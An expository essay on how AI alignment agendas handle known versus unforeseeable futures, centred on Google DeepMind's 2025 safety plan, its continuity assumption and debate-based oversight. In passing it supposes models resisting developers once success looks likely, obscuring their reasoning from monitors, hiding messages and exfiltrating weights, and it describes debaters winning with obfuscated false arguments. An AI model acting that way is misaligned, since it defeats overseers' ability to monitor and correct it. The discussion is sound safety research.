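# Closed and open assumptions about the future in AI alignment research agendas

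## What closed and open assumptions about the future are

AI alignment is the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems acceptably compatible with human values. Work on it falls into research agendas, which are loose clusters of papers and organisations with similar methods or aims. Most agendas concern systems more capable than any in use today, so they rest on beliefs about the future: what technology the systems will run on, how fast they will improve, what might go wrong, what people will want from them, and which institutions will oversee them.

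A closed assumption is a premise that people know a particular feature of the future well enough to plan around it, at least as a list of possibilities with probabilities. An open assumption is a premise that the feature may take forms nobody can list today. Someone who gives three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% can be quite unsure what will happen and still hold a closed assumption, because the three add up to 100%, leaving no probability for anything else. Most alignment researchers do not use these labels, so applying them takes some interpretation.

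Almost every agenda is closed about some features of the future and open about others, so it makes little sense to call a whole agenda closed or open. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025), a survey by Arb Research, gives many examples. On technical paradigm, its entry on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown) treats it as likely that companies will develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with something like their current methods. Researchers on an agenda called High-Actuation Spaces allow for later AI on quite different hardware, where tools for inspecting today's neural networks would stop working. Approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities do not jump sharply when computing power and research effort rise gradually, is a closed assumption about pace. Tests of whether a model could help make biological or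 chemical weapons presuppose a known kind of danger, while people who build layers of filters and monitors around a model hope to stop attacks that nobody has described yet. Proponents of another agenda want to derive an AI system's values from the civic principles of the liberal tradition, which makes the agenda more or less closed about institutions and deliberately open about what a good life is.

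### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unawareness

*How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) classifies the ways a person can fail to know the future by what the decision-maker lacks. Under risk, the decision-maker has a full list of possibilities and a probability for each, as with a fair die. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the decision-maker has no defensible probabilities, even if the list is complete. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example. Anyone can write down a range of prices, but Keynes wrote in 1937 that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

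Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities at all. In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch gave the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. Radioactivity had only recently been discovered, and nobody knew it could supply power, so nuclear energy would have been missing from the forecaster's list of possibilities rather than included with a tiny probability.

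*Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) sets out a framework in which people behave differently toward an event they think improbable than toward one they have never conceived of. An event is null, in the decision theorist Leonard Savage's sense, when it makes no difference to a person's choices, in effect because the person gives it probability zero. Someone who has considered a new energy source and ruled it out has made a judgement that others can dispute, whereas a person who has never conceived of it hasn't judged it at all.

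Unawareness also affects the probabilities a person already holds. The economist G. L. S. Shackle pointed out in the 1950s that probabilities over a complete list must add up to one, so any probability given to a newly noticed possibility has to come from the others. If five hypotheses have probability 0.2 each and a sixth is added at 0.1, each of the five drops to 0.18 (if they are reduced equally), even though there is no new evidence against them. Including "something else" on the list from the start reserves some probability for new possibilities, but that entry has no content, and it is hard to see what evidence could support one number for it over another.

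Many decision theorists would call all this unnecessary. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage showed how to infer a person's subjective probabilities from the bets they will take, so probabilities are always available. Svetlova and van Elst observe that this leaves aside where the probabilities came from and whether they are any good. According to Walker, Savage thought the theory sensible only in "small worlds", where people can think through the possible consequences before they act, and not in large ones such as high finance or the macroeconomy.

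Under these definitions, a closed assumption treats a feature of the future as a matter of risk, while an open assumption allows that the planner may be unaware of some possibilities. Knightian uncertainty falls between the two, because the planner trusts the list of possible outcomes but not the probabilities assigned to them.

### Predicting the growth of knowledge

Some unawareness is just lack of effort, and a few more people in the room would fix it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that some of it is there for good. Popper's target was historicism, the belief that social science should predict the course of history from its laws, patterns or trends. Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, reprints the argument and turns it against longtermism, the view that improving the far future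 is a leading moral priority. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is a mistake.

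Few people would deny step 1, and steps 4 and 5 concern the ambitions of social science, so the argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defends that step by arguing that predicting the content of a discovery amounts to making the discovery, so "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper also limited the argument. It still allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and it rules out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the events being forecast.

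Deutsch, following Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction comes from a good explanation, one whose rivals have failed under criticism, while a prophecy claims to know things that depend on what people have yet to discover. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, though strictly only if no future civilisation moves the planet. They can also calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but Deutsch told Walker that there is no way to estimate that chance for objects from the Oort cloud or another galaxy.

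Deutsch also imagines that the energy forecaster of 1900 had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming. The forecaster might have concluded that the world would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century, and that there would therefore be no global warming. This would have been wrong, because an environmental movement that nobody in 1900 could foresee turned people against nuclear energy.

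In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch goes further than Popper's five-step argument. He writes that when new knowledge will significantly affect events, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" (quoted on Noah's notes, a personal website). On this view, a planner gains nothing by replacing firm forecasts with probabilities. Deutsch therefore rejects estimates like the philosopher Toby Ord's, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

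Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes perhaps the neatest objection to step 2. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and lack now, then nobody has it now by definition, but this does not show that any such knowledge will turn up. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they are bound to fail some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they do not know. The objection works against Popper's claim to a strictly logical proof. It matters much less to a planner, because the same article concedes that the past was full of discoveries nobody anticipated and that the future probably will be too. That expectation is strong enough to support an open assumption.

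A more practical reply is that planners rarely need to know the content of future discoveries. Some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. In an exchange that Masrani summarises, Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the related point that scientists already make useful projections of the climate, and that forecasting AI may be a harder task of the same kind. For instance, one can work out what a given amount of computing power would cost in a given year if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continued. Masrani answers that climate science uses universal physical laws, whereas Moore's law is a trend, and trends stop. A child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani is right about trends, but climate projections don't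 rest on physical laws alone. Warming in 2100 also depends on emissions, which depend on batteries, reactors and treaties that do not exist yet.

The practical reply works for chess. Anybody can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move, because the rules fix the possible results in advance. The price of computing power is similar, because it is a number and a forecaster can only be wrong about its size. How well AI forecasters do in practice is an empirical matter. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a new kind of AI system might cause harm. So a closed assumption about the pace of AI progress can be reasonable in a plan even when there are no good grounds for one about the kind of danger. Even a correct broad forecast can lead to bad decisions, as the nuclear example shows.

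### Two plans and a scenario nobody listed

The importance of the distinction between closed and open assumptions depends on how badly a plan fails in scenarios it doesn't anticipate. Suppose Plan A closely fits three expected scenarios, while Plan B is adaptive, and the people running it spend part of their effort keeping options open. That effort makes Plan B less effective in the expected scenarios but helps in others.

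| Scenario | Probability | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, most likely | 0.5 | 90% | 70% |
| Listed, less likely | 0.3 | 80% | 70% |
| Listed, least likely | 0.2 | 70% | 70% |
| Unlisted | unknown | 10% | 50% |

If we count only the listed scenarios, plan A succeeds 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 83% of the time, compared with 70% for plan B. Plan A does at least as well as plan B in every listed scenario, so its overall chance of success is at least as high whatever probabilities we assign to them. Knightian uncertainty about the listed scenarios is therefore no reason to switch to plan B.

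If the unlisted scenario has probability q and the probabilities of the other three shrink in proportion, A's success rate becomes 0.83(1 − q) + 0.10q, and B's becomes 0.70(1 − q) + 0.50q. They are equal when 0.13(1 − q) = 0.40q, which gives q = 0.13/0.53, or about 24.5%, and B is the better plan when q is higher than that.

Under unawareness, nobody can defend a value for q. Someone who says 10% and someone who says 40% will choose different plans, but neither can justify their number with a frequency or an explanation, because the scenario has no description to derive one from. Counting how often comparable fields ran into surprises would be a start on estimating q, but it would not supply the 10% and 50% in the table's last row, which also affect the threshold. The threshold would rise to about 39% if A succeeded 30% of the time in the unlisted scenario, and fall to about 18% if B succeeded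 70% of the time there.

Some economists have tried to do without a single probability. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory allows a decision-maker to hold a set of probability measures and choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Svetlova and van Elst consider it the most prominent attempt to bring Knight's distinction back into economics. Here, the rule only replaces the disagreement over q with one over its upper limit, because both plans do worse as q grows. The worst case is therefore always the highest q in the set, and the rule favours B exactly when that value is above 24.5%.

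Arguing about why A would fail outside the list is more productive, because the answer depends partly on how A works, which people can study now.

### Learning about systems that do not yet exist

Alignment researchers need to know how a method will work on AI systems that do not exist yet, so the usual routine of building, testing and repairing is less effective than it is in medicine or construction. Nora Ammann, an alignment researcher, calls this a problem of epistemic access. Ammann's series *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment* examines which strategies for gaining such knowledge look promising and what assumptions they depend on.

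Ammann describes three ways of coping, each resting on a different assumption about the future. Researchers can tinker with current machine-learning systems and hope that the lessons carry over to more advanced ones. They can study idealised agents using decision theory, which doesn't tie them to today's technical paradigm but requires them to assume that real systems will come to resemble the ideal. Or they can study intelligent behaviour in nature, for example in biological evolution or human societies, assuming that intelligence is a real phenomenon whose features will also appear in artificial systems.

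Tinkerers in particular have to worry about distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested an AI system and those it later meets. Many shifts are easy to list. For example, an engineer who knows that a self-driving car trained in sunshine will meet snow can collect data on snow. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, gives a reason to expect shifts that are much harder to list. Physicists can often estimate how a gas in a box will behave later by averaging over what it might do now. This method fails for a system that strongly optimises the world, because such a system makes improbable states probable, and an average over what it might do now gives those states almost no weight.

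In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) applies this to testing. Most AI research sets out to show what a system can do, but alignment researchers have to show that it will not do certain things, including under conditions no evaluator tried. Navaie calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. Since the possible inputs and outputs of a general-purpose system are effectively unbounded, no finite set of tests can give complete assurance. Navaie still sees testing as useful, just as clinical trials make claims about treatments more reliable even though they cannot include every kind of patient.

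The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists thirteen core difficulties. The one addressed by the most agendas, 29, is that goals learned in training may not generalise correctly to new situations. This suggests that the field takes the problem seriously, but the count doesn't measure how open those agendas are. One team may train a model against a long list of distribution shifts, while another may try to understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has listed.

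### Reading assumptions from theories of change

Researchers rarely list their assumptions about the future, but many publish a theory of change, the chain of steps by which they expect their work to lead to a safer outcome. A reader can infer most of the assumptions from it by asking what has to stay true for each step to lead to the next, what would make the steps fail, and what the plan postpones.

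In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of deception. This works only if models keep reasoning in text and the text reflects what produces the answer. Arb Research notes that pressure in training could break this by teaching models to obscure their reasoning. The plan leaves for later how to supervise a system that does not reason in readable text, so it is closed about technical paradigm. It is fairly open about the kind of danger, since someone reading a model's reasoning may notice a bad intention that nobody had thought to look for.

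Shimi offers a checklist that helps in finding what would break a plan. It has six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing:

- the problem has bounds, and people can estimate them;
- researchers can experiment on the thing itself;
- they can safely fail and try again;
- present behaviour is a fair guide to future behaviour;
- they can study the thing apart from its surroundings;
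- it responds to interventions in a straightforward way.

Engineers on the Apollo programme relied on trying again: parts broke constantly, and they went on testing and fixing until the parts held. Shimi thinks a serious failure with a powerful AI system might allow no second attempt. The aim of the list is to get researchers to argue for these assumptions where they believe them, although Conjecture, the AI company where Shimi wrote it, expects all six to fail by default. (The name there for the assumption about surroundings is "closedness", which is narrower than a closed assumption in the sense used above.)

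In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity make itself safe from existential catastrophe before it enters a "Long Reflection" on which kind of future is best. "The rest can wait," Ord writes. The proposal makes a closed assumption about the kind of danger, at least enough to say which work comes first, and deliberately leaves human values open. Masrani, a critic, attributes historicism to the same pages, meaning a duty to help along a final stage that is coming anyway. But Ord only recommends an order of work. Ord also puts the chance of catastrophe at one in six, and so plainly does not think a good ending is inevitable.

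The 2025 *Shallow Review*, the third edition, covers about 70 agendas through some 800 links. For many of them it gives a theory of change and a target case, meaning how hard alignment would have to be for the work to help. In the optimistic case, models' written reasoning is faithful and deception does not come easily to them. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread and models hide messages in ordinary text. These cases measure difficulty rather than openness, since researchers can prepare for the worst case and still work from a fixed list of what it contains.

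The review is a very convenient index, but while some entries quote researchers directly, the reviewers wrote many of them themselves. They say that almost all of the subject is outside their specialties, that they spent about two hours on each entry, and that the target cases are their best guesses, though they did ask 50 researchers for a quick check. One entry covers iterative alignment, the everyday work of improving models by adjusting their outputs. The assumptions in its theory of change include that things are "generally smooth", that deception without practice is hard, and that alignment is a "superficial feature" of a model. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work, and probably few of them would endorse the list. It is better read as an outsider's reconstruction, possibly a correct one, of what would have to be true for the work to succeed. The review also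 leaves out policy and strategy, so anyone who wants the assumptions behind a governance plan has to go to its authors.

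## Google DeepMind's plan and the assumption of continuous progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the assumptions behind its safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives five, with the evidence for each and the design choices that follow. The plan has 30 authors and concerns severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

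Shah and colleagues prefer to handle most risks of a new technology by deploying it in stages, watching for problems and fixing those that appear. This doesn't work when the first incident could be a catastrophe, so developers have to prepare for such risks before they have much evidence. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. The drawback is that precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary.

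DeepMind's researchers work now on risks that could arise from capabilities they can already foresee, and defer other risks until they know more about the capabilities involved. For illustration, they consider a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Deferring a risk is safe only if there is some warning before it arises, and the plan relies on approximately continuous AI progress to provide that warning.

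### The other four assumptions

The plan makes a closed assumption about the technical paradigm. Shah and colleagues assume that progress will keep coming from more computing power and data, from learning and search, and from algorithms that use these inputs more efficiently. This includes tools and agents built around today's models, but excludes emulations of human brains and systems that barely learn. In support, they note that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and they cite an estimate that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. Because systems that learn need a signal that indicates which actions are good, much of the plan is about producing that signal and deciding where to apply it.

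This assumption could fail in two ways. If the current paradigm stalled, much of the research would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a different paradigm took over, the dangers would remain but many of the plans would no longer apply, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

DeepMind also assumes that AI will not stop improving once it matches the best humans. Chess programs, for example, kept improving past that point. The top program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8%. Human overseers will therefore struggle to judge some of what AI systems produce. DeepMind's response is scalable oversight, which it calls amplified oversight. This covers methods for judging the work of systems more capable than their overseers, usually with help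 from AI. In debate, for example, copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers.

The plan leaves timelines much more open. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but they don't give a probability. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Shah and colleagues also recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction.

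Because time may be short, Google DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, one that a developer could put into practice quickly whenever the need arose. The plan concentrates on mitigations that fit into today's training process, such as better feedback during training and monitors that check a model's outputs. It leaves out research that might take many years to produce results, although Google DeepMind thinks such research is worth funding. An anytime approach handles uncertainty about dates well, but it depends heavily on the closed assumption about paradigm, because a mitigation built for today's training process will be ready when needed only if the dangerous system is trained in a similar way.

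The remaining assumption is that progress could accelerate, because AI systems could do AI research and so help build better AI systems. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to see when this would run away. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *c* a fixed stock of computing power. If AI does all the research, the research input is *cA*, and efficiency grows according to

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

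Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research input helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If λ/β is greater than 1, then γ is also greater than 1 and growth is faster than exponential. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate of λ/β is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Median estimates for several other areas, including computer vision, are above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model is also crude. It ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, and it holds the total stock of computing power fixed, which makes it underestimate growth. So runaway growth is little more than a possibility to plan for. The resulting design choice is to give AI systems a growing share of the safety work, so that this work can speed up too.

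### Continuous in inputs, not in time

Shah and colleagues define approximate continuity as general AI capabilities rising fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. The assumption sets no limit on how fast capabilities rise in calendar time. It would still hold if automated researchers did a year's worth of research in a month and a year's worth of progress followed. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but still very steep.

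Suppose that AI systems advance in eight equal steps of capability, each resulting from a similar increase in inputs, and that testing a new system and fixing the problems found takes six weeks. Approximate continuity holds whether the eight steps take two years or two months.

| | Eight steps in two years | Eight steps in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Time between steps | 13 weeks | about 7.6 days |
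| Testing and repair at today's speed (6 weeks) | done 7 weeks before the next step | done after 5 more steps |
| All of it 12 times faster (3.5 days) | not needed | done about 4 days before the next step |
| 12 times faster, except for 2 weeks of human decisions (about 16 days) | not needed | done after 2 more steps |

In the slow case, researchers can fix each system before the next one arrives, but in the fast case, if they work at today's speed, they would be repairing a system five generations old. DeepMind's answer to acceleration is to speed up safety work by the same factor, which restores the original margin. The last row shows that this depends heavily on having no slow human step left in the process. Approximate continuity therefore doesn't guarantee time to react without the further assumption that safety work, including the decisions people make about it, can keep up.

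If both assumptions hold, Shah and colleagues' approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". They can plan for what might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, test the plan on each new generation of models, and correct assumptions that turn out to be wrong. For example, they can strengthen the sandboxes in which models run before any model can copy its own weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) to an outside computer.

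### The evidence for continuity

Part of the case for continuous progress comes from technology in general. When thousands of people work on improving something, the work splits into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one problem usually improves overall performance by less, because the other problems remain bottlenecks or because it is only one contribution among many. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched history for exceptions and found several jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace still concluded that such a jump in AI is fairly unlikely, and Shah and colleagues agree.

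Shah and colleagues also cite Owen (2024), who extrapolated scores on two broad AI benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. These results are good evidence that performance improves smoothly, but 20 points is a wide margin for a safety plan, since a forecast of 60% would be compatible with anything from 40% to 80%.

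Progress on individual tasks is more erratic. Models sometimes get no better at a task as they get larger, then improve suddenly. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% and found only a few. They describe GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test of reasoning about past bets. Both models used roughly ten times the training computation of the previous model, or more, so intermediate models might have improved more gradually.

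Some jumps also come from the way people score the task. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) explain many apparent jumps in this way. But as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, this explanation does little to make jumps predictable. Safety usually depends on whether the model can do the whole task, and researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

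Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the most compelling reason to expect jumps in the future. For instance, once a model can reason coherently for long enough, many new abilities might appear together. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds, yet rarely progress discontinuously. They also mention a danger that studies of scale leave out. Someone outside the company might discover a new way to use a released model, which would suddenly give millions of people access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

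There is fairly strong evidence that overall capability rises smoothly, but DeepMind's plan also requires that dangerous capabilities not arrive unnoticed. Benchmarks measure only tasks that somebody thought to include, so smooth progress on them is weak evidence about dangers nobody has listed. Shah and colleagues partly address this with gradual deployment, because many users will probably find abilities that the company missed. This works much less well for a model used only inside the company, or for a harm that is severe the first time it happens.

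### What the plan leaves for later

The plan puts off several risks until there is more evidence about them:

- **Superintelligence.** AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would probably have capabilities that nobody has considered. Shah and colleagues defer the new risks these would bring, because they don't yet know what the capabilities are.
- **Goal drift.** A system that learned powerful new concepts while running might come to understand the world so differently that its goals changed, undoing the effects of its safety training.
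- **Self-modification.** They expect AI systems to speed up AI research by doing the kind of work human researchers do, and defer the risks of a system that edits its own weights.

The plan does include goal misgeneralisation (the failure of learned goals to carry over to new situations) and superhuman concepts that people can't easily follow. It defers goal drift because models were still poor at learning new skills as they went along, and because current architectures give up much of their capacity for long sequential reasoning in exchange for efficient training. Both reasons are facts about the technology of early 2025, and Google DeepMind recommends that developers keep monitoring how well models learn new skills.

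The plan does not cover structural risks. These are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. For example, people might gradually lose influence as they hand over more decisions to AI. Shah and colleagues think such risks often require new norms or institutions, which an AI company is badly placed to supply, and they call governance at least as important as the technical work. They also exclude accidents in which a system causes harm without knowing it, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe cases unlikely.

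The plan's discussion of misuse includes another assumption, outside the main list, that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised developers. If they came from combining many components that are each easy to reproduce, safeguards on any one component would be useless, because an attacker could rebuild it without the safeguards.

### Mowshowitz's objection

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises DeepMind for publishing its plan and accepts most of its assumptions, but calls the assumption of continuous progress "scary as all hell". To Mowshowitz, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps from the outside. He expects more jumps, with larger effects on society, once AI speeds up AI research. DeepMind could answer that its assumption is about progress relative to inputs, and that all three models used far more inputs than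 their predecessors. That would be correct, but people who have to cope with a new model would still experience a jump.

A more serious problem is that smooth growth in capability doesn't imply smooth change in behaviour. A model might resist its developers only when it estimates that its chance of success is above 50%. If a small gain in capability raises that estimate from 45% to 55%, the model switches from cooperating to resisting, and tests on the earlier model would have shown nothing wrong.

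Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, largely concedes this point. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next was unlikely, but that a model's tendency to behave badly could change a lot because it depends on details of training. Developers therefore need to test that tendency again in each new model. According to the host, Robert Wiblin, Shah also accepts some risk that safety methods will stop working once AI systems are powerful enough to take over, but thinks researchers can make progress now on the underlying problems, such as overseeing superhuman systems. The remaining disagreement, which continuity of capability can't settle, is about how well methods refined on weaker systems carry over to systems that powerful.

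Mowshowitz also wants a plan in case the assumption suddenly fails. Someone inside the company needs to know who may raise the alarm, when they should do it and what happens next, and the company should commit in advance, because there will be strong pressure to carry on. Shah and colleagues allow for emergency efforts after an occasional surprise, but consider these too demanding to be a general strategy. In the interview, Shah said the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and that if it were unprepared, the options would include slowing down, pausing or going to governments. But Shah opposes binding commitments, because researchers change their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, for example, many of them wanted to train models on more writing about alignment, and now many would rather filter it out.

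That is a good reason not to commit to a technical method, but a weaker reason not to decide in advance who can stop a training run, because that decision doesn't require knowing what the surprise will be. A procedure for stopping a run would also help in unlisted scenarios and would add little burden in the others.

Mowshowitz also objects to deferring some risks, because even a risk that everyone sees coming can arrive quickly, and some research takes years, so waiting for warning may mean starting too late. Mowshowitz suspected that DeepMind was already wrong to consider goal drift a distant problem. Shah replies to people who want a complete plan for superintelligence that nobody can list all the problems it will raise, let alone solve them in advance. This open assumption about the kind of danger is reasonable, but it supports waiting only if the closed assumption about continuous progress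 is right.

### What would count as a discontinuity

Shah and colleagues say that sudden improvements are tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. It is too general if it happens across the model's abilities at once. A jump in one ability is more tolerable because the model's other abilities will usually still limit it. They don't give numerical limits for frequency or generality, and Mowshowitz complains that it isn't clear what would break the assumption.

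A fairly clear case would be a new model, trained with perhaps twice the computing power of the previous one and a similar amount of research effort, that went from near chance to above 90% on many unrelated tasks. To recognise less extreme cases, researchers need a common scale for models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides one by statistically combining many benchmarks, giving each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. Two of its co-authors, Shah and Samuel Albanie, also co-wrote the DeepMind plan. The podcast AXRP (2025) interviewed Albanie about continuity and acceleration.

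Ho and colleagues show that their method can detect rapid acceleration. But an upward curve in scores plotted against release dates is evidence of acceleration, which the plan allows for. A test of approximate continuity would have to plot the scores against computing power, data and research effort. Outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used, and research effort will be hard to measure even from the inside once AI systems do much of the research. If researchers measured that effort by the progress it produced, no jump could count against the assumption. They would need an independent measure, such as the number of hours AI systems spend on research.

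DeepMind has not announced any change to the five assumptions. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the 2025 plan "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has changed in ways that fit a plan built on early warning. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, extend safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An April 2026 update adds lower capability levels meant to reveal less extreme risks sooner.

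The team's priorities have changed more than its assumptions. It used to avoid working on the safety of current Gemini models, partly because they seemed poor analogies for future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think current models likely resemble the ones that will substantially accelerate AI research closely enough for alignment work to carry over. They also want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive that research themselves. This makes the team's work depend even more on the current paradigm continuing. The team is also preparing for one possible change to that paradigm, in which new architectures reason without writing the steps down. It has developed a measure of how far they can do this. If models' written reasoning stops being informative, the team plans to rely more on AI control, which aims to prevent serious harm even from a misaligned system.

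## Scalable oversight through debate

Google DeepMind's plan counts on AI-assisted oversight once people can no longer judge an AI system's work unaided. Debate is one of the most developed proposals for providing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, see a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other one.
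3. A human judge, who may know far less than either debater, decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both become more likely to argue in ways that win.

After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate. Human judges have limited time, so developers would probably train another model to imitate them and use it for most debates.

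Debate is open about what AI systems will propose. Nobody needs to list the possible plans, proofs or tricks beforehand, because the opposing debater has an incentive to look for flaws in whatever is proposed. But debate also relies on the closed assumptions that the judge's standards are stable and good enough to recognise the better argument, and that hard questions break into parts small enough for the judge to check.

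### Why honesty might win

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to check that claim, instead of comparing the beaches, weather and everything else about the two places. If both debaters choose their strongest points, the arguments they make are evidence about the ones they skipped. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single move in a game of Go can still see from the final score which professional is probably better.

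The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Debate works only if an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and the judge can recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. Training also has to find the best strategies and stay near them.

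The mathematical case replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If a single AI system proposes solutions for it to check, it can handle NP, the questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs. With a debate of polynomial length, it can handle PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially long.

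For example, suppose a debater states how many primes there are below 2^1000 and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent says which, and the debaters repeat the process on that half. After about 1,000 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript to reach the right verdict.

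However, the PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Arguments too tangled to check

This turned out to be a serious problem when people played the game. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. For example, the debate might be about a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly confirm that the number has factors. The dishonest one claims that it has none, because there are none below some value X and none above it. One of those two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

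Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, but they found they could build less obvious ones for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step holds up. One debater says it probably has no errors and the other says it probably does, but the judge could see the same thing when an expert's argument is correct.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can check, which removes the main advantage of following only one line of it.

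*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) keeps the single line of argument but gives the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims. An estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was, provided it named the right direction.

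Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from an error hidden from everyone, including itself.

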